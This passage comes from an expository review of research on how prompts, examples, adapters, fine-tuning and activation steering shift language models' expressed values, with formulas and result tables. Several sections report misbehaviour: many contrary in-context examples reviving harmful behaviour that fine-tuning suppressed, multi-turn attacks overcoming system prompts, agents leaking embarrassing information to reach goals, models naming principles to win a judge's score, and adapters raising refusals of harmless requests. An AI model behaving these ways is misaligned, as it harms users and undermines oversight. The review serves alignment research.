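Prompts could set the strength of many values, but models differed in how much their answers changed. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when told to reject a value. Even a prompt to strongly reject benevolence or universalism left their answers close to normal. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 changed a lot in both directions, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 were in between. Gemma-3 was also the judge, which may have affected its result.

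The values also differed in how much prompts could shift them. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most rights became stronger on request but were hard to weaken. Security mostly moved down, probably because the models' usual answers already supported it so strongly that there was little room for an increase.

On the Bayesian account, training gives a tuned model a strong prior for a speaker who cares about other people, so prompting it to be less benevolent should be harder than prompting it to be more benevolent. A test by Bell and colleagues fits this prediction. They replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a list of principles and ran Reflect on 500 prompts designed to provoke harm. The answers became more combative, but the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests, and it refused 12% of the prompts outright. Safety training could also produce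 this result by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, whatever kind of speaker it has inferred.

When Kim and colleagues named two similar values in a prompt, the effects roughly added up. With opposed values, models tended to favour one. For example, when told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, they often reduced one sharply and only slightly reduced, or even raised, the other. When the prompt named five values at different strengths, the one with the strongest positive target dominated, and negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. The instruction bottleneck may therefore be more specific, with a model given a list of values expressing mainly the one the prompt stresses most.

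### Mentioning a value and acting on it

All these scores depend on how a judge reads a text, and a text can express a value that has no effect on what it recommends. Suppose a prompt tells a model to value honesty, and a manager asks for a glowing reference for a poor employee. The model could begin by saying how much honesty matters and then write the glowing reference. A judge that looks for signs of honesty might score this above a plain refusal to exaggerate.

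Jiang and colleagues found answers of this kind, which got high scores for Schwartz values by naming them and adding generic remarks, even when the answers had little to do with the question. The researchers therefore weighted the scores by relevance. This weighting is a partial remedy, since the reference in the example is entirely relevant to the manager's request.

The gun example from Reflect has the same weakness. The revised answer satisfies the principle by adding a paragraph about cultural perspectives, but its practical advice stays almost the same. Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on revised answers, which raised its average score without any principles in the prompt from 1.68 to 4.60. But Reflect worked less well with fine-tuned models than with an ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned to name principles and copy the structure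 of good answers, so their self-evaluation missed real faults.

The model judges evidently rate answers much as people do, but this doesn't settle the matter, because people may also give credit for a value that an answer only mentions. In the PICACO study, agreement between GPT-4o and three people was as high as 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the Reflect study, GPT-4.1 and human participants agreed on whether an answer violated a principle in 81% to 89% of cases, about as often as the participants agreed with one another.

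A better test makes the model choose between actions that express different values. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a steered model should be faithful to the stated value, not just change its output. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, came closer to testing this. From 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, they made 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions written to express different Schwartz values. When asked which action best fitted a named value, four models were right 88.7% of the time on average. When told instead to act as a person who strongly holds the value, the models were less accurate, but accuracy fell by only 3.9% on average for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most affected model.

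So the named value usually decided the choice. Without one, ten models made nearly identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, so the instruction must have moved them away from a shared default. But the task was easier than most real requests, because every question included one action that clearly matched the value, while the manager who wants a reference doesn't offer the model an honest option.

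The same study shows why asking a model about its values is a poor check. The models' answers to a standard values questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices, compared with 0.41 for people.

The moral reasoning in a model's answer is also weak evidence of how the model chose that answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave models six moral dilemmas and classified their justifications using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The justifications were at the two highest stages, but the models' choices depended mostly on the dilemma, not the stage. For example, nearly all models broke a rule in the dilemma about stolen food, and nearly all followed one in the dilemma about a doctor.

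Comparing a model's predictions with real people's answers is another way to test whether naming values does more than make the model mention them. Kim and colleagues used 5% of the data from a set of opinion surveys to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups. They then had models predict each group's most common answer to survey questions. Predictions were more accurate when the prompt included a value profile than when it only named the group, by 2.5 percentage points for Qwen3, 4.5 for Phi-4 and 2.3 for GLM-4. These gains are much smaller than one might expect from the shifts in tone.

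### Values in long conversations

Most of these tests used a single question, with the value instruction close to the answer. In a long conversation, thousands of tokens may separate the instruction from the answer. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compared prompts against small additions to a model's weights, mainly in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

They started from Anthropic's constitution, a public document that describes the values its Claude models should have. Claude Opus 5 used it to write about 18,000 stories and conversations in which an AI acts on those values under pressure. The researchers also made a control set in the same way from a handbook about careful work, which contained nothing about values. They trained one adapter on each set. An adapter is a small matrix that a program adds to a model's existing weights W. Subtracting the control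 adapter from the other removes effects that both sets share, such as style and format:

W + α(A_constitution − A_control)

The strength α can be changed while the model is in use. Dherin and colleagues showed that a prompt also effectively changes the network's weights, but that change depends on the text the model is processing, while an adapter makes the same change at every token.

A system prompt about safety protected the model about as well as the adapters did when a harmful request came soon after it. The researchers then inserted passages from old books between the prompt and the request. As the passages got longer, the prompt became less effective and eventually did worse than no prompt, while the adapters remained effective. In conversations where an attacker adapted to the model's replies over several turns, the adapters with the control subtracted raised the rate of successful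 defence by about 30 percentage points, far more than the prompts did.

Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the model attends less to a system prompt as more text follows it. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, models similarly gave less weight to old coin flips. If models also give less weight to older value instructions, repeating the instruction later in the conversation should help, but the study didn't test this.

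The adapters also reduced several kinds of misbehaviour in simulated conversations, including ones that an automated auditor steered toward misaligned conduct. In those conversations, even a prompt that summarised the constitution had no significant effect. In another test, models acting as agents could leak embarrassing information to reach a goal. The adapters almost eliminated the leaks, and the constitution prompt worked better than the safety prompt, perhaps because it was closer to the decision. The control adapter weakened the model's defences against harmful requests, so the benefit came from the content about values, not from extra training.

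At the standard strength, the adapters raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused by 10 to 18 percentage points, more than the prompts did. They also made the model worse at coding and using software tools, though its knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Prompts are still easier to write and replace. The study covered models with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may keep following a value instruction for longer.

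## Showing values through examples

An example can settle a question that an instruction to respect tradition leaves open, such as whether a woman should give up her job to look after her father. Several examples can also show how much weight one value has against another, which is hard to state in a sentence.

The same examples can fit several readings, however. Suppose three examples show a speaker who agrees that immigrants fill useful jobs, agrees that they enrich a culture, and disagrees that they cause crime. The speaker may favour immigration, defer to economists, or agree with any sentence that sounds positive. These readings lead to different answers about tariffs, and on the Bayesian account, which reading the model favours depends on its prior.

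*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared descriptions of people with examples of their choices, using models that process images as well as text. A description alone did not bring the best models' choices closer to those of the person described. Real examples of the person's choices did, and they worked just as well without the description.

### Survey answers as demonstrations

*Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) was an early attempt to convey a culture's values this way. It used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, family and trust in institutions. Each of the 237 test questions was a sentence with a blank and two options, such as whether religion is important or unimportant to the speaker. Each prompt included five more of these sentences as demonstrations, each completed with the majority answer from the target country.

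All five models were instruction-tuned. Each first answered every question ten times without demonstrations. The researchers kept the questions on which at least one of the ten answers differed from the majority's, added demonstrations, and checked whether the models gave the majority's answer more often. The table shows the results in English, with the United States as the target.

| Model | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
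|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 14% |
| Command R 35B | 65% | 8% |
| BLOOMz 7B | 51% | 31% |

The method also worked in other languages, with the target changed to a country where each is spoken. Command R improved on 72% of questions in Vietnamese, and BLOOMz improved on 69% in Greek. Mistral did less well in Romanian, improving on 59% of questions and getting worse on 33%.

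These figures overstate the benefit. Some of the first ten answers differed from the majority's by chance, so a second ten would often have looked better even without demonstrations. The test also left out the questions that a model had already answered perfectly, where its answers could only have got worse. For Llama 3, these were about half of the 237 questions.

Demonstrations that shared many words and letter sequences with the test question worked better than random ones from the same survey. This suggests that the models partly carried over answers from similarly worded questions, rather than only inferring a country's general outlook. When Choenni and Shutova asked Llama 3 to explain its answers, the explanations usually described a pattern in the content. One described a speaker who distrusted the press and parliament but trusted the courts and police, and predicted that the speaker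 would distrust the government. A few gave no reason for agreeing except that the earlier answers had agreed. Choenni and Shutova caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model chose its answer.

### Choosing the most informative examples

Similarity is a rough guide to which examples help. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, derived a more exact rule from the Bayesian account. They write the model's answer a to a prompt x as a mixture over personas φ:

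p(a | x) = ∫ p(a | x, φ) p(φ | x) dφ

This is the posterior predictive again, with personas as the latent concepts. To make a target persona dominate the mixture, the demonstrations have to raise its posterior, which by Bayes' rule is

p(φ | x) = [ p(x | φ) / p(x) ] × p(φ)

The prior p(φ) is the same whatever the demonstrations are, so the best demonstration is the one with the largest ratio in the brackets. In logarithms, the rule is to choose the statements with the highest

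δ = log p(x | φ) − log p(x)

Suppose the target persona would make one statement with probability 0.02, and the model gives it probability 0.01 in general, for a ratio of 2. A second statement has probability 0.001 under the persona and 0.0001 in general, for a ratio of 10. If the persona's prior probability is 0.01, the first statement raises it to 0.02 and the second raises it to 0.10. The second statement is better evidence even though the persona is 20 times less likely to make it.

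The original model supplies p(x). To estimate p(x | φ), Choi and Li fine-tuned a copy of the model on a pool of statements about the trait, which took about a minute. They used the copy only to choose examples. The original model then received the three statements with the highest δ, each with the persona's answer, and answered new questions.

The experiments covered 99 traits, such as agreeableness, narcissism and an interest in literature. For each trait, a collection from Anthropic has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The model had to answer yes or no to whether it would make each test statement, so guessing would score 50%. The models tested were Llama 2 and Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters each, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-J could not follow the yes-or-no format without examples.

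| Prompt | Llama 2 (tuned) | Vicuna | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 65.5% | 50.1% | – |
| Name of the persona | 53.9% | 50.0% | – |
| One-sentence description | 74.9% | 50.4% | – |
| Three random examples | 79.7% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Three similar examples | 84.6% | 71.5% | 55.9% |
| Three examples chosen by PICLe | 88.1% | 78.6% | 67.0% |

PICLe outperformed random selection by 8.4 points for Llama 2, 5.8 for Vicuna and 8.6 for GPT-J. It outperformed selecting similar examples by 3.5, 7.1 and 11.1 points, in the same order. Even random examples did better than naming or describing the persona, at least with these models from 2023 and earlier.

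Taking the ratio was essential. When the researchers chose the statements that were most probable under the fine-tuned copy, Llama 2 scored 72.1%, less than with random examples. The Bayesian account predicts this, because a highly probable statement is often one that many kinds of speaker would make. For the interest in literature, the most probable statements included one about reading being an important part of the speaker's life. The ratio favoured longer statements, including one about discussing what poems mean and how writers' lives shaped their work.

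The experiment follows the derivation only loosely, however. The pool contained both statements that the persona would make and ones it would reject, and the copy trained on both. For a narcissistic persona, for example, it therefore modelled statements about narcissism more than statements a narcissist would make. In a second experiment, Choi and Li used only statements that fit the persona, as the derivation requires. PICLe then scored 93.1% on Llama 2, compared with 92.4% for choosing examples by similarity and 91.5% for choosing them at random. Removing the statements that the persona would reject helped much more than ranking the rest. PICLe also scores each statement separately, so it could choose three nearly identical statements, and the second and third would add little evidence.

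How much the examples changed the model's output also fits the idea of a prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from Llama 2's usual output was 0.07 for agreeableness and 3.44 for narcissism. Meta had tuned the model to be helpful and harmless, so it was already close to an agreeable persona and far from a narcissistic one.

### Labels that predict one another

Both of these methods need people to supply the answers in the examples. Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, has a base model guess them instead. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for tasks that are too hard for people to label reliably. ICM relies on the fact that answers produced by a single concept help predict one another. For example, if a person says that religion is very important, one can guess whether that person prays.

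ICM starts with a set of unlabelled items, such as claims to mark true or false. It looks for the labels with the highest score

U = α Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other items and their labels) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each item xᵢ, the base model gets all the other labelled items as demonstrations, and p is the probability it gives to the label yᵢ. Two labels that each have probability 0.9 given the other contribute 2 log 0.9, or −0.21, compared with −1.39 if each has probability 0.5. α sets the weight of predictability relative to the penalty for contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. Without that penalty, the search can get a high score by giving every item the same label.

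There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the base model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries the consistent combinations of the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
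4. It keeps the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T).
5. It lowers T and returns to step 2.

T works like a temperature. A high value at the start lets the search accept some changes that lower the score, so it can escape bad initial labels. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted when T is 10 and a 14% chance when T is 1.

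Wen and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the labels this produced. The resulting models reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. They scored 68.0% at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from individual people.

They also built a task on which the method should fail. They preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on synthetic documents had similarly failed on concepts absent from their training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states more generally that maximising coherence works when the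 pretrained model's prior closely approximates the process that produced the data. For a group's values, this presumably depends on how well the training text represents the group.

### Group values without human labels

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to produce examples of particular groups' values. For each group, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B labelled a set of items. The instruction-tuned version then received a description of the group, the labelled items and a new question. The researchers used the base model for labelling because tuning seems to reduce the variety of values a model can represent. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) likewise reports that post-training erases differences between cultures.

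They used four benchmarks:

- GlobalOpinionQA has survey questions from many countries. The researchers used 180 questions and 13 countries, and the model had to identify each country's most common answer.
- OpinionQA does the same for Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States.
- Persona-Tailoring asks which of two replies a type of user would prefer. One type wants brief, factual replies, and another wants empathy.
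- OvertonBench has open-ended political questions. The model writes an answer, and a judge model scores from 0 to 5 how well it represents a political group.

On the survey benchmarks, the "human" labels were the actual majority answers. The items were the same whichever labels the prompt used.

| Benchmark | ICM labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 81.9% | 81.0% |
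| Persona-Tailoring | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | 4.29 | 4.44 |

With only the group's description, the model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. It also scored lower on the other two benchmarks than it did with examples, for every type of user and every political group. On OvertonBench, examples raised the score for Republicans from 2.80 to 3.88. The score for Democrats rose only from 4.75 to 4.80 because the model already represented them well.

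Three of the benchmarks test whether a model can predict a group's answers or preferences, not whether it holds the group's values. In GlobalOpinionQA, for example, the model judges claims of the form "most people from Brazil would answer this way", so the latent concept is a set of facts about Brazilians rather than the character of the speaker. Only OvertonBench has the model write an answer that reflects the group's views, and none of the benchmarks tests whether the model would give advice based on those views.

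The result held less well for smaller models. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models from three families. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the largest Llama matched the human labels, and most of the others achieved half to two thirds of the gain. On three of the four benchmarks, the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples.

### Coherence at equal accuracy

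ICM's labels worked as well as human labels even though many were wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 72% for Pakistan to 89% for Germany. For users who like scholarly, nuanced conversation, 58% of the labels were correct, not far above guessing, yet they still raised the model's accuracy from 65.8% to 70.0%.

Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm in classification, but on GlobalOpinionQA, examples with random labels scored 61.4%, lower than using no examples. Mahbub and colleagues therefore tested whether the labels worked because they were coherent. They randomly changed ICM's labels to make them less coherent while keeping their accuracy within half a percentage point of the original, then averaged the results over five label sets made this way.

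The less coherent labels did worse on all four benchmarks, and in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The size of the effect is less certain. The paper reports that coherence added about eight points on both survey benchmarks, and that on GlobalOpinionQA the less coherent labels did no better than no examples. But its detailed results for GlobalOpinionQA are 63.9% without examples, 67.0% with the less coherent labels and 71.7% with ICM. On these figures, coherence accounts for 4.7 of the 7.8 points gained, and accurate labels help somewhat even when they are less coherent.

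Wen and colleagues had found the same advantage on other tasks, and suspected that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. The Bayesian account makes this more precise. Suppose the intended persona would give the expected answer to an obvious question 95% of the time, and some odd persona would do so half the time. A wrong label on this question has probability 0.05 under the intended persona and 0.5 under the odd one, so it divides the odds of the intended persona relative to the odd one by ten. On a question where both personas are evenly divided, a wrong label doesn't change the odds. ICM's mistakes probably fall mostly on evenly divided questions, since it picks labels to which the model assigns high probability, while random changes also produce wrong answers to obvious questions. Two equally accurate sets of labels can therefore provide very different evidence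 about the group.

The test also did not isolate coherence, because the random changes made individual labels less plausible for the group as well as making the labels fit together less well. Labels that were each plausible but did not fit together would separate the two effects, but nobody has tested such a set. Copying from similar questions could also explain part of the advantage, because coherent labels tend to agree across similar questions. A stronger test of inference would use examples on one topic, such as religion, and questions on another, such as the economy. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that a small model fine-tuned on some political topics improved on others only to the extent that the topics were related.

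It is also unclear whether producing coherent labels requires ICM's search. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried a simpler method called bootstrapping, in which a model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. On the tasks that Wen and colleagues used, bootstrapping combined with a check for contradictions recovered 83% to 100% of the gain from correct labels, while random labels alone recovered 53% to 93%.

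Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. The method is slow too, because each step requires a new prediction for every labelled item. Labelling 256 items took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. None of these tasks concerned a group's values, so the results don't directly contradict those of Mahbub and colleagues. But Mahbub and colleagues did not compare ICM with bootstrapping, which might have worked as well in much less time.

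### Asking people where the model is unsure

The averages hide large differences between groups. On GlobalOpinionQA, examples from ICM helped a great deal with Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the failures to sparse or unrepresentative training text. They suggest asking people a few questions, chosen where the model is least certain:

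1. ICM labels all the questions for a group.
2. The program finds the label with the lowest probability given the others.
3. A person supplies the correct answer to that question.
4. The program fixes this answer and runs ICM again to choose the remaining labels.

They tested this on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries with the lowest scores. They did four runs per country, each with one human answer and a different quarter of the questions held back for testing. The researchers call these experiments simulations, so the answers presumably came from the survey data. They compared the method with choosing questions at random and with active learning, which picks the questions that the model answers least confidently when it has examples in its prompt.

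| Questions put to people | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability under ICM | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Active learning | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| Random | 61% | 54% | 42% |

The questions ICM chose worked best in all three countries. The improvement over having no human answers is harder to judge. The paper reports a gain of 33 points for Nigeria from a "roughly even" start, but a rise from about 50% to 70% would be only 20 points. All runs used the same random seed, so chance may have played a large part. Results for the other ten countries did not improve significantly.

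The choice of countries also makes this weak evidence about groups that are rare in pretraining data. The researchers chose the countries for their low scores, and Britain is almost certainly not rare in English text. Nobody measured how often each country appears in the training data.

In all three countries, adding human answers lowered the labels' coherence scores but made the predictions more accurate. The most coherent labels that the model could produce for these groups were therefore partly wrong.

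### Concept or stereotype

A coherent set of examples should identify a concept more clearly, but that concept may be a stereotype. A stereotype is highly coherent because each trait predicts the others. If the training text describes a country mainly from the outside, ICM may find the labels that fit the outsiders' view. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), citing work by Wang and colleagues, describes two ways simulations of groups go wrong. In misportrayal, a model reflects what outsiders think of a group more than what its members say. In flattening, it ignores the differences between members.

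The experiments provide some evidence about misportrayal. Choenni and Shutova took their demonstrations from survey answers by people from each country, so outsiders' views could not enter through the examples. ICM's labels come from the model, but Mahbub and colleagues scored the resulting predictions against real survey answers, so a badly mistaken stereotype would have lowered the score. This may have happened with Brazil, though they did not check whether the errors matched common stereotypes.

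Neither study measured flattening. Both used a country's most common answer as the target, so a model that gave every member of a group the majority's opinions would score 100%. If 55% of a country's people held the majority view on each of ten unrelated questions, only about one person in 400 would hold it on all ten. Mahbub and colleagues say that they also compare the predicted and actual spread of opinion, but the figure they refer to contains only accuracies. Their results for Independents are suggestive, because Independents disagree with one another more than members of either party do. On OpinionQA, ICM's labels were about 90% accurate for Democrats and Republicans and brought gains for both, but the labels for Independents were only 76% accurate and brought no significant gain.

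Choi and Li's statements described single traits, so their experiment had no real group to stereotype.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested ICM for a different kind of bias. They had four models judge statements that people of 213 identities have, or should have, various human rights. The models wrongly denied a right in 12.0% of cases as base models, 9.9% as tuned models and 4.1% with ICM. This is reassuring about open prejudice, but the test doesn't measure how a model portrays a group's beliefs. It is also flawed because every statement affirms a right, so marking them all true would produce no errors, and a search for mutually predictable labels tends to favour giving everything the same label.

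Other work suggests that models can make simulated people too alike. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than the real people they stood for on 154 of 164 measures. Adding detail to the descriptions may not help, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) found that richer descriptions made simulated people more alike and often less accurate. Models can also reject plausible combinations of traits. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant on the grounds that the combination was contradictory. A method that rewards coherence by the model's own standards could exclude such people from its examples.

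Labels chosen for coherence may also track a feature other than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave models political statements and asked which were true. Most methods that used no human labels sorted the statements by political leaning, which was more prominent than truth. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. With a country's values, the prominent feature might be how religious or rich the country is, and labels could coherently reflect that without capturing what its people think on a particular question.

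Building several sets of examples or descriptions for a group, instead of one, can preserve disagreement within it. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) draw many value profiles from a country's survey answers, turn each into a description, and combine the model's responses to all of them. They aim to predict how a population divides on a question, so a model that gave everyone the majority's opinion would do badly on their test.

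## How examples interact with fine-tuning and with instructions

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or to favour certain values, but long runs of contrary examples in a prompt can bring the suppressed behaviour back. One explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the underlying disposition in place but lowers its prior probability, so enough examples can restore it. Fine-tuning might also damage the disposition itself, or make the model respond less to examples. Which of these happens matters for safety and for users with unusual but legitimate values, who may want a tuned model to express those values.

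There is a theoretical reason to expect a lower prior. Reinforcement learning on human preferences usually penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal outcome of this training as

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(β·r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π is the tuned model's probability, r is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. For any two answers, it follows that

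log odds after tuning = log odds before tuning + β × (difference in reward)

If the starting model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the worse answer has a probability of 0.7% at β = 5 and 0.005% at β = 10, but never zero. If the difference in reward also doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, examples shift the tuned model's log odds exactly as much as they shift the starting model's. This is the prior-only account of fine-tuning. A real network can depart from it because training only approximates the ideal and the reward may depend on the rest of the prompt.

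### A scaling law for examples

To test the prior-only account, one needs a formula for how behaviour should change as examples accumulate. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one from Bayes' rule. Suppose every example in a prompt shows the same behaviour. Let ρ⁺ be the prior probability of that behaviour and ρ⁻ the prior probability of the alternative. An example has probability P⁺ under the behaviour and P⁻ under the alternative. After n independent examples, the posterior odds are

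(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) × (P⁺ / P⁻)ⁿ

The posterior predictive, or forecast probability of another such example, is

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)ⁿ⁺¹ + ρ⁻(P⁻)ⁿ⁺¹] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)ⁿ + ρ⁻(P⁻)ⁿ]

Real examples vary in length and informativeness, so Arora and colleagues replace n with Kn, where K is the efficiency of in-context learning. The exponents become Kn + 1 and Kn. At K = 0.5, for instance, a model needs two examples to gain as much evidence as it would from one at K = 1.

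If P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.5 and K = 1, each example multiplies the odds by 1.8. The table compares priors of 0.1 and 0.001.

| Examples | Posterior, prior 0.1 | Forecast, prior 0.1 | Posterior, prior 0.001 | Forecast, prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

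With the higher prior, the odds become even after about 4 examples, and with the lower one after about 12. Cutting the prior a hundredfold therefore delays even odds by only about eight examples. To delay them until the hundredth example, fine-tuning would have to lower the prior to about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. If fine-tuning only changes priors, it is a weak defence against a long prompt.

Other changes would leave different traces in the curve.

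| What fine-tuning lowers | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| The prior, ρ⁺ | The same curve starts later, by a fixed number of examples |
| The efficiency, K | The curve stretches, so every stage takes proportionally more examples |
| The probability of the behaviour's own examples, P⁺ | The curve levels off lower, and more examples cannot raise it |

In the worked example, cutting K to 0.25 would raise the number of examples needed for even odds from 4 to 15 with the higher prior, and from 12 to 47 with the lower one.

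### Fine-tuning on synthetic data

Arora and colleagues first tried the formula on GINC, the synthetic documents with five hidden concepts, where they knew the true prior. They pretrained transformers with up to 16 layers on equal amounts of text from each concept. The priors they recovered from the models' behaviour were noisy but roughly equal, consistent with the training data, and K rose with the length of the examples. When they fitted the formula to only the first 5% of each curve, its average error on the rest, relative to the average probability, was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three non-Bayesian formulas. When they used the first 10%, however, a simple power law did better than their formula for the three largest models.

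They then fine-tuned the models on text from one concept. After a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger models, the fitted prior jumped to that concept. Light fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, but heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the models gave to the correct tokens within the other four concepts. With enough training, examples no longer brought those concepts back. So even in this simple setting, the claim that fine-tuning changes only the prior holds for light fine-tuning but not for heavy fine-tuning.

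Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed more of what the models had learned. In these experiments, the preferred text came from one concept and the rejected text from another. DPO lowered the probabilities within every concept, even the preferred one. This can happen because its objective depends only on how much more likely the preferred text becomes relative to the rejected one. If their probabilities fall from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.05, the ratio still rises from 2 to 6. As DPO continued, all the formulas fitted the curves less well.

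### Base and tuned versions of Llama

Arora and colleagues tested natural-language prompts on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The prompts contained examples from two reasoning tests, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests. The Bayesian formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve, which does not assume Bayes' rule. Because other formulas fit equally well, the researchers say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The Bayesian formula also fit poorly on the harmful requests, which matter most for alignment. Its error there was above 0.4 for five of the seven models, and the other formulas did no better overall.

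Arora and colleagues then compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful answers and for the three unpleasant personalities, but with enough examples the posterior still approached 1. They conclude that instruction tuning merely changes the prior.

Their own estimates of the other parameters don't fully support this. The table gives K and P⁺. For the personality tests, P⁺ is averaged over the trait and its opposite.

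| Test | K, base | K, tuned | P⁺, base | P⁺, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

On the personality tests, K fell by more than half, but the tuned model may still update about as fast as the base model, because the evidence from one example is K × log(P⁺/P⁻) and P⁺ rose. The researchers do not list P⁻. If it were 0.4 for both versions, a Machiavellian example would add about 0.07 to the base model's log odds and 0.06 to the tuned model's. The tuned model would then update at a similar rate and eventually take on the personality more consistently than the base model.

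On the harmful requests, fine-tuning lowered P⁺, the ceiling on the forecast, from 0.85 to 0.39. If the fit is right, no number of examples could make the tuned model as likely to begin a harmful answer as enough examples could make the base model, so fine-tuning changed more than the prior. The estimate is rough because the formula fitted this test much less closely than the personality tests.

Liu and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer misaligned responses after 32 reckless demonstrations than after eight. The formula also cannot describe this drop, because with two possible behaviours and P⁺ above P⁻, its forecast can only rise as demonstrations are added.

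### Activation steering as a change of prior

Experimenters can shift a model's starting point directly through activation steering, which means adding a vector to the network's internal activity while it runs. The vector is typically the average activity over texts that show a trait, minus the average over texts that show its opposite.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined steering and examples in one formula:

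log odds of the trait = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constants a and γ set how much the steering and the examples count. An exact Bayesian would gain the same amount of evidence from every example, so the last term would be proportional to N. Earlier work had found that models learn more slowly than this, so Bigelow and colleagues add the discount α. With α = 0.5, four times as many examples provide only twice as much evidence.

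The steering term follows from assuming that the log odds of a trait depend linearly on the network's activity along some direction. Adding m times that direction then changes the log odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. This constant shift has the same effect as changing the prior, but one could equally call it extra evidence, so a good fit does not show that the network stores a prior.

The formula predicts sudden changes in behaviour. The table gives the probability that the model's answer matches the trait if b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

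| Examples | No steering | Steering adds 2 | Steering subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
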